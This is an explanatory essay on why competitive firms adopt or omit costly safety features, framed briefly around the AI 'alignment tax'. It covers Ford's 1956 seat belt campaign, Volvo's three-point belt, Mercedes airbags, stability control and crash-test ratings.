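# How competitive industries adopt costly safety features before and after the law requires them

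## Why a firm may leave out a safety feature it can afford

A safety feature is any part, design change or working practice that makes an accident less likely or less harmful, such as a seat belt in a car or a relief valve at a chemical plant. Some firms add such features because they expect higher sales, fewer lawsuits, a better reputation or some other gain. Others wait for a mandate, a legal requirement that every firm in a market fit a feature, meet a test or run a safety programme. Voluntary take-up, the share of products, buyers or firms that have a feature when no law requires it, varies greatly between features. The obvious explanation is that firms adopt cheap features and resist expensive ones. Cars, airlines, aircraft, chemical plants and banks provide a long record for testing that explanation.

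Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask the same question about AI developers, who compete hard and may also face extra costs for safety. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes from making an AI system safe, compared with the less safe alternative. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10 percent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly predicts that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when its tax is low.

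### Who gains

The buyer of a safer product is less likely to get hurt, and the seller may be able to charge more for it and may face fewer claims. Other people can also benefit, but the market does not fully reward the seller for protecting them. Economists call harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured not only the people in the car but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase.

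Leave those outsiders aside for a moment, and suppose that buyers know exactly how dangerous each product is. Then the market does rather well. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, sets out the standard model. Let p be the cost of making the product without any safety spending, s the safety spending per unit, q(s) the probability of an injury at that level of spending, and L the injury's cost in money. An informed buyer compares products by their full price:

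full price = p + s + q(s)L

Sellers compete to minimize the price of the product plus the buyer's expected injury costs, so each spends on safety until another dollar would save the buyer less than a dollar in expected injury costs. A seller who spends less than this loses customers, so competition makes products safer in this model. Even a monopolist chooses the same level of safety, because it earns more from a safe product at a high price than from a dangerous one. A firm that leaves out a worthwhile feature must therefore be unable to collect enough of the feature's benefit in revenue. Greed or fierce competition alone doesn't explain the omission.

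Firms often leave out a safety feature because buyers or managers do not recognize the danger it would reduce. Sellers invest only up to the reduction in risk that buyers perceive, which may be very small. Some risks are latent, meaning that ordinary use does not reveal them, so neither buyers nor managers see them until an accident. Driving to work, for example, does not show how a car's frame will behave in a collision. Geistfeld imagines an unsafe design that raises the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Out of every 10,000 owners of the unsafe design, 9,998 would still have no injury to report, so word of mouth would take a very long time to show which design is safer.

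Geistfeld cautiously suggests that makers of safer products may not advertise their safety because people overestimate a risk once somebody draws their attention to it. A seller who talks about injuries may frighten customers away from its own product. Insurance also weakens demand for safety. A buyer whose health policy covers the whole cost of an injury, at a premium that doesn't depend on what he buys, has no financial reason to pay for safety, though Geistfeld calls this case extreme because few policies cover everything. Brand names and a minority of careful shoppers give sellers some reason to make safer products, because a seller who wants repeat business has a reputation to protect. Geistfeld doubts that this is enough, because people can learn little about a product's safety from a year without an accident.

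### The adoption condition

These gains and costs fit into one line. A firm that cares only about profit will fit a feature as standard equipment, with no law to make it do so, when

v + l + r > c + f/n

On the left, v is the extra amount the average buyer will pay for the feature, l is the accident and liability losses the firm avoids per unit sold, and r is the gain per unit from a better reputation or from averting regulation. On the right, c is what the feature adds to the cost of making one unit, which may be quite different from the feature's retail price. The fixed cost of design, testing and tooling is f, and n is the number of units over which the firm spreads it. If being first to market is profitable, the right side should also include the cost of delay.

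Lives saved enter the condition only through v, l and r. That is a harsh picture of a firm, and Askell and colleagues, who make the same assumption, don't find it plausible as a description. They treat it as something like a worst case, because people who run companies or work in them also care about harm, and their other motives will mostly favour safety.

To illustrate the condition, here is an example loosely modeled on a 1956 Ford and its optional seat belts, though all the numbers are invented. A car sells for $2,000 and earns its maker $100 of profit. A safety feature would add $25 to the unit cost. The average buyer values it at $10, though one in seven values it at $25 or more. For now, f, l and r are all zero.

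Suppose first that the firm sells the feature as a $25 option and one buyer in seven orders it. The firm recovers the feature's cost, still earns $100 on every car and loses no customers, but six cars in seven are built without the feature.

Now suppose the firm makes the feature standard and its rivals do not. If it raises its price by the full $25, the average buyer gets $10 worth of safety for $25, and a rival's plain car becomes the better deal by $15. If it raises its price by only $10, the average buyer has no reason to leave, but the firm's profit falls from $100 a car to $85 while its rivals still earn $100. The firm can afford this, because it still makes money on every car, but the $15 it gives up is 15 percent of its profit, even though it is less than 1 percent of the car's price. The condition gives the same result. With v at $10 and c at $25, a profit-seeking firm leaves the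 feature out unless l and r together come to more than $15.

Once the law requires the feature on every car, no rival can offer the plain $2,000 car. If all the firms raise their prices to $2,025, each again earns $100 on every car it sells, and none loses customers to another. But the average buyer now pays $25 more for a feature he values at $10, and some people will keep their old car for another year. If 1 percent of buyers do so in a market of a million cars, the industry loses 10,000 sales and $1 million of profit. An industry can therefore have reason to fight a rule that treats all its members alike. The law may still benefit the average buyer if he values the feature at $10 only because the risk is hidden.

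Firms may prefer a market in which every car has the feature, for instance because each bad crash hurts the whole industry's reputation. Even so, no firm gains by adding it first. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

### What a firm can recover alone

The example assumes that a firm acting alone can recover little of its cost and that firms acting together can recover nearly all of it. Economists have measured how much firms recover in each case, though for ordinary business costs rather than safety features. They call the share of a cost change that ends up in the price the pass-through rate.

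One estimate of how much of a cost change a firm passes on in its prices comes from a court case in which the US Federal Trade Commission tried to stop a merger between two office-supply chains, Staples and Office Depot. Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, related Staples' prices to its costs for 30 identical products that both chains sold in 1995 and 1996. When the calculation included only Staples' own costs, the pass-through rate was 57 percent. When it also included Office Depot's costs, Staples' estimated pass-through rate was about 15 percent for a cost change that it alone experienced and about 85 percent for one that hit both chains. The merging firms objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens. The objection is fair, but a second set of products, which the firms' own expert had matched for another purpose, gave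 nearly the same rates.

The gap is even wider in oil refining. Between 2008 and 2015, the American fracking boom made crude oil much cheaper for some refineries than for others that made the same fuel. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used this difference to isolate each refiner's response to its own costs, and found that a one-dollar change in those costs moved its prices by only 5 to 7 cents. They then simulated a carbon tax on all refiners, with a matching charge on imports, and estimated that buyers would bear 96 percent of the tax.

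Petrol and pens are close to the worst case for a firm that alone bears a cost, because customers can buy the same product elsewhere. Cars differ from one another, so a carmaker with loyal customers should recover more of the cost. Ashenfelter and his co-authors show that, in theory, a firm with some market power and a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a cost that it alone bears, while a firm under perfect competition passes on none. A safety feature also differs from a rise in crude oil prices because some buyers want it. The studies therefore support the direction of the effect in the worked example much better than its size.

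NBER's *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the refinery study, reports that refiners passed on 20 percent of cost changes within one market, 35 percent of national ones and 95 percent of global ones. A national safety rule may therefore leave a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals build and sell under other laws. In the simulated carbon tax, 45 percent of refiners, the cleaner ones with dirtier competitors, raised their prices by more than the tax cost them. A firm that can already meet a safety standard cheaply may also benefit from a mandate in this way.

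### Why the size of the cost can mislead

A firm may leave out a feature even when c is small, because the left side of the condition can be smaller still. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, proposed a standard that tests how hard a pedestrian's head strikes the hood of a car, and estimated that it would save 67 lives a year. Car buyers may pay nothing extra to protect pedestrians. If v is zero, a $5 change to the hood (an invented figure) meets the condition only if fewer lawsuits or a better reputation would be worth $5 to the firm. Buyers may also pay nothing extra for their own protection when the risk is latent. And l is limited, since a firm can't pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues point out that firms may therefore give too little weight to the very largest accidents.

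Nor does a large c rule adoption out. Imagine a device that costs $300 and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident for which the maker would have to pay $5 million. The expected saving, l, is $500 a unit, and the firm fits the device even if no customer has ever heard of it. A maker of luxury cars might fit the same device for a different reason, because its customers will pay $400 for it. (These figures are invented too.)

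The cost of a feature also depends on how many cars have it, because the fixed cost per car is f/n. Suppose the $25 feature in the earlier example also has a fixed cost of $1 million, and the firm sells 700,000 cars. If the feature is standard, the fixed cost is $1.43 per car. If it is an option that 100,000 people order, the fixed cost is $10 per car, so the firm must charge $35 to break even, and some of those people will then decline. A feature can therefore stay expensive because few people buy it, and a mandate can lower its cost by spreading the fixed cost over more cars.

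The size of the cost would predict voluntary adoption well only if v, l and r were similar across features and industries, and there is little reason to expect that. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive in established industries. They argue this but do not measure it.

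### What a mandate can demand

The type of standard a law sets affects both what compliance costs and how a firm can evade the rule's purpose. A design standard specifies the device or method a firm must use, such as a lap belt at every seat. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a limit on the force that reaches a dummy's head in a crash test, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based standard requires a firm to analyse its own hazards and run a programme to control them. Coglianese and Lazer studied rules of this kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection in *Management-Based Regulation*. Under a self-assessed standard, the firm produces the measurement that determines whether it complies, as when a bank calculates the riskiness of its own loans.

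Few real rules are purely design or purely performance standards, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation. Self-assessment can also be combined with any of the other types, because it concerns who does the measuring. For example, a crash-test limit is a performance standard whether the government or the carmaker runs the test.

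## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and optional seat belts

In 1949 Nash Motors, a small American carmaker, installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. When it checked a year later, it found only 1,000 in use. George Romney, head of the company that had absorbed Nash, later told a congressional subcommittee that customers had wanted the dealers to take the belts out. In the autumn of 1955, Ford began to advertise safety more heavily than any carmaker had before. It gave up the campaign within months, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

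In *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) argues that Ford's experience supports the opposite conclusion. Most of the figures below come from him, and they deserve more trust than some of his conclusions because he relies heavily on Ralph Nader, the car industry's best-known critic.

Nash's trial is weak evidence for either side. Nobody had run a serious campaign to explain belts to the public, and low use among people who hadn't asked for belts does not show how many others would have paid for them. Romney himself took a milder view by the time the 1957 models appeared. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024), part of a history of federal road safety policy, reports that he welcomed the new interest in safety and remarked that some innovations do better "on a second try".

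### Why drivers did without belts

By 1955 the case for seat belts was fairly good. Researchers at Cornell University, who collected detailed police and medical reports on crashes, had found that ejection from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford matched 81 cars that had belts with 81 that did not, by make, weight, speed and type of impact, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. The sample was small, but the result agreed with what aviation researchers had learned from plane crashes. In 1954 the American Medical Association had urged carmakers to consider belts for every car.

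Many drivers thought that a person thrown clear of a crash had a better chance of surviving, and that a belt would trap them if the car caught fire or sank. Cornell's data showed fires in 0.2 percent of injury-producing accidents and submersion in 0.3 percent. Other complaints were better founded. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in 1956, every colour of webbing stained the test fabric.

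Seat belts were also a nuisance to buy and install. The brands that Consumers Union listed as acceptable averaged about $10 per belt. Installation took two to three hours because the installer had to drill through the car's floor and bolt a reinforcing plate underneath. In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, the belt also ran past sharp metal edges that could cut it.

Buyers could not tell a good belt from a bad one. No agreed standard for car belts existed until the Society of Automotive Engineers published recommendations in November 1955. An earlier attempt by the American Standards Association to set one had failed after the carmakers' trade association opposed it. Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two thirds failed, with broken buckles, torn stitching and anchors that gave way. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options. So even a driver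 who fully understood the danger had good reason to pay less for a belt than a sound one would be worth.

### General Motors' opposition

General Motors (GM), which sold half of all American cars, resisted seat belts, arguing that they might injure people and that customers did not want them. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, told a reporter, "We're just waiting to find out if they are any good." GM also refused to help pay for the Cornell research. Ford and Chrysler covered half of the project's budget between 1955 and 1957.

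Gandelot chaired the trade association's committee on seat belts in 1955. Its engineers, some of whom cited 40 years of driving experience, concluded that belts were not essential and that recommending them would be unethical until someone had shown that they did more good than harm. Some of their medical evidence came from an Ohio State University experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped it. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's findings, and the association never published them. Ronan takes much of this from a single magazine article of October 1955, so the details are less certain than the broader account of GM's hostility to belts.

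GM apparently had a commercial motive as well. Ronan quotes a critic who said the company thought any suggestion that driving was less than fun would hurt business. Geistfeld's idea that safety advertising may frighten a seller's own customers applies here to a whole industry. If Ford's pictures of crashes persuaded some people to put off buying any car, GM would lose the most sales because it had half the market.

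### What Ford offered, and at what price

In 1955 Robert McNamara, later US defense secretary, took over the Ford Division, which sold the company's Ford-brand cars. He told sceptical colleagues that the government would soon step in if the industry did nothing about safety. The gain from averting regulation is part of r in the adoption condition. Ronan thinks McNamara also cared about safety for its own sake and needed something to advertise in a year when the Ford had hardly changed and Chevrolet had a restyled car.

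The "Lifeguard" package had five parts. Three came as standard equipment on every 1956 Ford:

- a steering wheel with a recessed hub, which gave way slowly when the driver's chest hit it
- door latches that held in a crash
- a mirror with a backing to hold broken glass

The other two features, seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors, were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to advertise safety. In one live television demonstration, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

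Ford kept seat belts optional because it was unsure that buyers wanted them. A belt cost the company about $5, so five belts in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, about five times what Ford was spending to advertise safety. Belts for the two front seats alone would have cost $15 million. Five belts would still have added only 1.5 percent to the average price of a car. Historical Statistics of the United States gives factory sales of 5.8 million cars in 1956, worth $9.75 billion, or about $1,680 each.

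The price customers paid is harder to establish because published figures range from $5 to $30, though most are consistent with each other. The option list in an enthusiast's archive, *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, gives $5 for a single belt, $18 for padding, and $27 for padding with two front belts, so the pair added $9. Ronan's figures, from a magazine published just before the launch, are $25 for belts with padding and $16 for padding alone, which is the same $9 difference. *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry for Ford's belt brochure, also describes the belts as a $9 option.

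Ronan also gives a figure of about $30 for a front pair with installation, which is hard to reconcile with Ford's prices. Ford charged $12 to install a pair, so a $9 pair would come to $21 installed. The total reaches $30 only if each belt cost $9, so perhaps someone counted the price of the pair twice, or some dealers charged more. The $5 list price for one belt matches Ronan's statement that Ford supplied the options at cost.

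### Who bought the options

Ford announced that 45 percent of its 1956 cars had shipped with padding and that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts. It said no option in its history had caught on so fast in its first year, and cited figures for earlier options as support.

| Ford option | First year | Share of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
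| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The boast is true of padding. Fewer buyers chose seat belts than automatic transmission, but more chose them than power steering. Both of those options cost far more than a pair of belts, so the comparison overstates the appeal of belts.

The range for belts comes from two conflicting figures. One is one in seven, or 14 percent, but Ronan also reports that 11.2 percent of 1956 Fords were ordered with belts, a figure he takes from a 1972 Harvard dissertation by Paul Halpern. The difference is about 45,000 cars out of the division's 1.47 million sales. The lower figure seems more reliable, since the higher one comes from a press release headed "Public Will Buy Safety". The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) gives 14 percent as the share of buyers who chose the whole Lifeguard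 package, which can't be right if 45 percent bought padding.

Either figure may understate demand. McNamara testified in 1956 that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying 50 a month, and that it could not keep its dealers stocked.

Ronan estimates that no more than 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars bought belts. If 11.2 percent of Ford Division buyers did, the figure for the rest of the industry was roughly 3 to 6 percent. Chevrolet offered lap and shoulder belts that year with little promotion, and few of its cars had even the lap belts, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. Ford's advertising and low price may therefore have doubled or tripled the share of buyers who bought belts, although people who already wanted belts may also have gone to Ford to get them.

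Price was not the main reason more buyers didn't order seat belts. Padding cost $16 to $18 and a front pair of belts $9, or about $21 with installation, yet three or four times as many buyers chose padding. Even if everyone who ordered belts also ordered padding, at least two thirds of the people who paid for padding went without belts. Some of them may have found that their dealer had no belts in stock. But unlike padding, belts had to be buckled on every trip, and many people thought they were dangerous. *The Outsider*, a profile of McNamara in Invention & Technology, reports that he had belts put in about a thousand company cars and that hardly any of Ford's own executives wore them.

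### Why Ford stopped advertising safety

In late January 1956, about four months after the launch, Ford's top management ordered its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. New advertisements followed in March, and by late summer they no longer mentioned safety. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a short history of the 1966 federal safety law, gives the usual explanation that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches because the model didn't sell.

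Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, while the industry's fell 26.6 percent from a record 7.9 million cars in 1955. Ford Motor Company's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. If safety advertising drove customers away, they did not, on balance, go to other manufacturers.

But Ford's managers were watching Chevrolet, which outsold Ford by 67,000 cars in 1955 and by 190,000 in 1956, according to Invention & Technology. Ronan's table of market shares, in percent, shows the same widening gap and also covers 1957.

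| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Division | 21.9 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Chevrolet | 22.8 | 26.3 | 24.3 |

The Ford Division gained market share in 1956, but Chevrolet gained more. GM's total share stayed at 50.8 percent, so its other divisions together lost as much share as Chevrolet gained. Pontiac and Oldsmobile both declined. These are net figures, and some Ford owners surely switched to Chevrolet. Still, the pattern looks more like the result of a successful Chevrolet restyling than of buyers abandoning Ford.

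The timing complicates this defence. GM pulled ahead from late December, while the safety campaign was still running, and early in 1956 it held 53.5 percent of monthly registrations to Ford's 27. By the end of the model year, after Ford had changed its advertisements, the shares were about 51 and 28.5 percent. That recovery could reasonably be read as evidence that "safety doesn't sell", although Ford also changed its terms of sale that year. Lee Iacocca, then a regional sales manager, had invented "56 for 56", which let customers put 20 percent down and pay $56 a month, and Ford took the offer nationwide. Invention & Technology credits it with saving the model year. Some Ford Division officials believed that the safety campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected, but their claim can't be checked without knowing what they had expected.

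Several critics suspected that GM had pressured Ford. Nader wrote that a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that GM also appealed to senior Ford managers who had once worked at GM. The story fits GM's known views and the date of Ford's order. But Ronan cites only Nader for the call and the appeals, and Chevrolet's surge would explain the order even if GM never called. The University of Illinois Archives describes the reasons for the retreat as still debated, which seems right.

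The best-known remark about the campaign is that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Invention & Technology attributes it to Henry Ford II, the company's head, in a profile published 47 years after McNamara left Ford, but doesn't name the reporter who heard it or the publication that first printed it. Ronan, who used congressional hearings and the trade press of the 1950s, doesn't mention the remark. Because it can't be traced to a first report, it is weak evidence of why Ford's management changed course.

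One model year is too little evidence to tell whether safety advertising helped or hurt car sales. A restyled rival, a slump, a credit offer and a change of advertising all fell within the same twelve months, and Ford did not set up a comparison by, for instance, running the safety advertisements in only some regions. The year does give a rough measure of how many car buyers would buy a belt at close to its unit cost. About one in seven did, after the most expensive safety campaign the industry had seen. A firm that looked only at that share had little reason to make belts standard, but one year of sales could not show whether the share would have kept rising.

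Ford also retreated less than the slogan suggests. Ronan writes that Ford added no new safety features for 1957, but the Federal Highway Administration lists recessed dashboard knobs, stronger door locks and a stronger frame among that year's changes. Ford kept the Lifeguard name and features until at least the 1959 models, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*. GM had begun to offer belts by late 1955, despite its objections, and its 1957 cars had recessed steering-wheel hubs and dashboard knobs. Both companies kept building in protection that worked without any action by the driver, though no law required it.

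Ronan attributes 200,000 deaths over the ten years before the 1966 law to Ford's reversal. He takes Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year and multiplies it by ten. Ford alone could have prevented far fewer deaths. Millions of older cars would have stayed on the road without belts, Ford built little more than a quarter of the new ones, and Nash had already supplied belts to 40,000 customers, most of whom left them unbuckled.

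## Volvo, Mercedes and safety features that spread without a law

In 1959, three years after Ford stopped advertising safety, the Swedish carmaker Volvo began to fit a better kind of seat belt as standard equipment. Volvo appears to have given the design away, but for years hardly any cars sold in America had it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay in favour of rewarding AI developers for safety work, gives the popular account, in which competitors thought Volvo short-sighted for giving the design away, but "the bet paid off" when Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

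### Volvo's three-point belt

Since 1957 Volvo had built its cars with anchor points for a diagonal belt, which crosses the chest but not the hips. The buckle sat at rib height, where it could injure soft organs in a crash. Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, had lost a relative in a road accident, partly because of such a belt's shortcomings. He asked Nils Bohlin, a newly hired engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, for a better design. Bohlin's three-point belt held both the hips and the chest, and its straps met in a V at a low anchor beside the seat. It stayed in position under load, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. These details come from Volvo's own history of the belt, which also mentions an earlier three-point design, the Griswold, whose straps formed a Y.

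Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on its three-point seat belt on 29 August 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office, DPMA. The American version is US patent 3,043,625. Volvo describes the patent as open, free for any carmaker to use. The belt became standard in the front seats of Volvos sold in the Nordic countries in 1959, and in the United States and Volvo's other markets in 1963. Volvo says buyers were sceptical at first, but DPMA reports that by 1961 more than three quarters of new cars in Sweden had safety belts of some kind. Volvo did not build three quarters of Sweden's cars, so many buyers of other makes must have had belts too.

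American carmakers were much slower. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a report for NHTSA, puts the share of new cars in the United States with three-point belts in front at 0.28 percent in 1965 and 0.65 percent in 1967. Volvo's imports may account for much of both figures. The share was only 26 percent in 1973 and reached 100 percent in 1974, when a federal rule required the belts. Volvo had offered carmakers the design for free 15 years earlier. West Germany also began to require belts in new cars in 1974.

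Cost is a poor explanation for this delay. Nearly every new American car already had front lap belts by 1965, so carmakers were leaving out only a shoulder strap and its anchor. A whole lap belt had cost Ford about $5 in 1956, and the extra strap can't have cost much more. A free patent lowers c in the adoption condition by the amount of the licence fee, but it does not change v, the amount buyers will pay.

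It is harder to say whether the belt was profitable for Volvo. Arbel gives no sales figures for it, and the brand's reputation grew over decades as Volvo added many other safety features. Volvo (2009) says the belt has saved more than a million lives, but that figure appears to cover belts in every make of car, many of which had them because of a law. By comparison, Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

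Volvo did not always go first. It announced a driver's airbag as an option on some of its 1983 models in the United States, at an expected price of $900 to $1,000, but never delivered it. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, a study for California's air regulator by Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), reports the episode but does not explain it. The precedent was discouraging, since General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with its own airbag option in the 1970s, but Mercedes-Benz took the risk.

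### How Mercedes made safety pay

Engineers once tried to make cars as rigid as possible. A rigid car comes through a crash in good shape, but it passes almost all the energy of the impact on to the people inside, as TÜV Nord's *A brief history of vehicle safety* explains. Béla Barényi, an engineer at Mercedes, divided the body into a strong cabin and two softer ends that crumple. The benefit follows from a simple formula:

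average deceleration = speed² / (2 × stopping distance)

If a car hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops within 10 centimetres, its average deceleration is about 98 times gravity. If the front end crumples by 60 centimetres, the average drops to about 16 times gravity. These distances are illustrative. Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, applied for a patent on the crumple zone in 1951 and first put it into production in 1959 with the W 111 saloon, according to DPMA (2017). Mercedes-Benz also began systematic crash tests in September 1959.

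Customers in a showroom cannot see how the front of a car will fold in a crash, so Mercedes had to tell them. Abeles and colleagues describe a television commercial from the 1980s in which a Mercedes engineer says the company never enforced its patent on the safety cell because "some things are more important than money". Mercedes had given up royalties, as Volvo had, and used that decision to advertise its cars.

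In January 1983 Mercedes announced an optional driver's airbag for some 1984 models in the United States, at $800 to $900. Its commercials showed crash dummies hitting the airbag in slow motion. The airbag became standard on every Mercedes sold there from the 1987 model year, and by 1989 the company was reportedly making money on it. Ford, meanwhile, was losing money on an $815 airbag option for the Tempo, one of its cheapest cars.

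The price of the car explains part of the difference. A $900 airbag adds 3 percent to the price of a $30,000 saloon. Renault, which sold much cheaper cars, estimated around 1980 that an airbag would add 15 to 20 percent. Mercedes could also pass on more of the cost because its buyers were loyal and had few close substitutes.

A small firm also has an advantage because it can sell mainly to buyers who value safety. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than one car buyer in ten ranked safety first. Mercedes sold about 78,000 of the 10.5 million cars bought in the United States in the 1988 model year, and buyers who ranked safety first could in principle have filled its orders several times over. General Motors, with a third or more of the market, had to sell to other buyers as well. Because the v in the adoption condition is an average over a firm's own customers, the same airbag at the same unit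 cost can be profitable for one firm and a loss for another.

Carmakers that adopt a safety feature early cannot charge a premium for it indefinitely. In Britain, where no law pushed carmakers towards airbags, Mercedes charged £1,433 for one until October 1991, then cut the price to £750. BMW and Volvo were about to offer airbags for £745 and £730 respectively. Abeles and colleagues suggest that either competition or falling costs prompted the cut. Airbags also remained mainly in expensive cars for some time. Only about 2 percent of new cars in the United States had one in 1988, and European luxury makers built more than half of those.

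### Anti-lock brakes, side airbags and stability control

The airbag is an imperfect test of voluntary adoption because American carmakers knew for most of its history that a mandate might come. Several other features spread widely without a rule requiring them. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when the car begins to skid. A belt pretensioner tightens the seat belt as a crash begins, and a load limiter then loosens it slightly to reduce the force on the wearer's chest.

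| Feature | Early take-up | Later take-up | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Most luxury cars, from the 1980s | US sales by 2001: nearly all European makes, under 70% of Detroit's cars, about half of Japanese makes | None of their own in the US |
| Side airbags | 0.3% of new US vehicles in 1996 | 97% in 2011 | No US rule names them, but a crash test phased in from 2011 to 2015 favours them |
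| Pretensioners and load limiters | 0.3% of new US cars in 1995 | 100% in 2007 | None in the US as of 2014 |
| Stability control | Mainly mid-priced and expensive cars, from 1995 | Over 90% of new cars in Sweden by mid-2007 | US 2011, EU 2011–2014 |

The figures for American cars come from Abeles and colleagues and from Kahane. The mandate dates for stability control come from the U.S. Department of Transportation and from SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute.

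New safety features nearly always appeared first in luxury cars. Side airbags appeared in Lexus, Acura, Audi and Cadillac models one to three years before they were common in Toyotas, Hondas, Volkswagens and cheaper GM cars. The main exception was GM's anti-lock brakes. GM's engineers designed a relatively inexpensive system, and from 1994 to 2001 the company fitted it to 80 to 90 percent of its cars, including economy models. Experts predicted that nearly every car would have anti-lock brakes by the end of the 1990s. For the 2003 model year, however, GM stopped making anti-lock brakes and side airbags standard on most of its vehicles.

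GM put its cost at about $160 a car for the brakes and $60 for the side airbags. Unit cost alone does not explain its decision, because it dropped the cheaper airbags as well as the brakes in a general effort to cut costs. The savings were large relative to its profits. The average net profit margin in the industry was around 1.4 percent, or about $286 on a $20,000 car, so removing $220 of equipment would raise the profit per car by about three quarters, before tax, if the price stayed the same.

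Buyers paid an average of about $470 for anti-lock brakes, roughly three times what GM said it spent on them, and $330 for side airbags, roughly five and a half times what it said it spent. Part of the difference covers development and dealers' margins, but a carmaker that sells a feature as an option may also earn more from a few buyers at $330 than from many at $100. At $330, someone who values side airbags at $200 goes without them, although they cost only $60 to supply. One industry official told Abeles and colleagues that 85 percent of buyers value safety features highly but only 15 percent will pay for them. The 15 percent figure is the official's estimate, not a survey result, but it is close to the one in seven buyers who ordered seat belts from Ford in 1956.

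Standard anti-lock brakes did not visibly help sales either. Across about 1,500 year-to-year changes in the sales of individual models, the average was a drop of 2,254 cars. Models that had just gained standard anti-lock brakes dropped by less, 1,377 cars on average, but there were only 50 of them and their results varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

Drivers pay for features they can see working. Almost every new American car has a rear-window defogger, though no federal standard requires one. People want defoggers because they clear frost off the glass. They had no statistically significant effect on crashes, according to a NHTSA evaluation that Kahane summarises.

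In early American data, stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 35 percent in cars and 67 percent in sport utility vehicles, yet most drivers never notice it. Safety Research & Strategies (2004), an American consultancy, reports the view that its parts are not obvious to customers and that even Ferrari drivers can't judge a car's handling with any precision. In 1997, Mercedes's new small car, the A-Class, rolled over in the elk test, which involves a sudden swerve. The company retrofitted the cars with stability control, which was not standard on most small cars at the time.

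Take-up in Europe then varied far more than differences in the cost of the device could explain. Euro NCAP's *ESC Fitment Survey 2008* found huge differences between countries in how widely carmakers offered stability control, although the same firms sold in all of them. Sweden was far ahead. Snow probably helped, since it makes the feature more valuable there than in Spain. A Swedish study in 2003, which the European Commission cites, found 22 percent fewer crashes among cars with stability control, and 38 percent fewer on snow. That year public agencies, insurers and the car trade in Sweden began a joint campaign for it. By late 2008, about five years later, about 98 percent of new cars there had it, three years before any European mandate took effect.

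### How crash ratings made protection visible

The buyers Geistfeld describes could not learn from experience which car would protect them in a crash, so they needed someone else to crash the cars and publish the results. NHTSA began doing this with 1979 models, through its New Car Assessment Program. It drove each car into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the tests the law required at the time, with belted dummies in the front seats. The program had no pass mark.

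Fewer than a quarter of the 1979 cars kept the forces on the dummies within the limits in NHTSA's own safety standard, compared with more than 60 percent of the 1986 to 1991 models. The average head injury score, where lower is better and 1,000 was the limit, fell from 1,052 in the first four years to 827 in 1987–1991. Carmakers had studied films of the crash tests and made many small changes. They reduced how much belt spooled out in a crash, kept the steering wheel away from the driver's head and stiffened the seat cushions.

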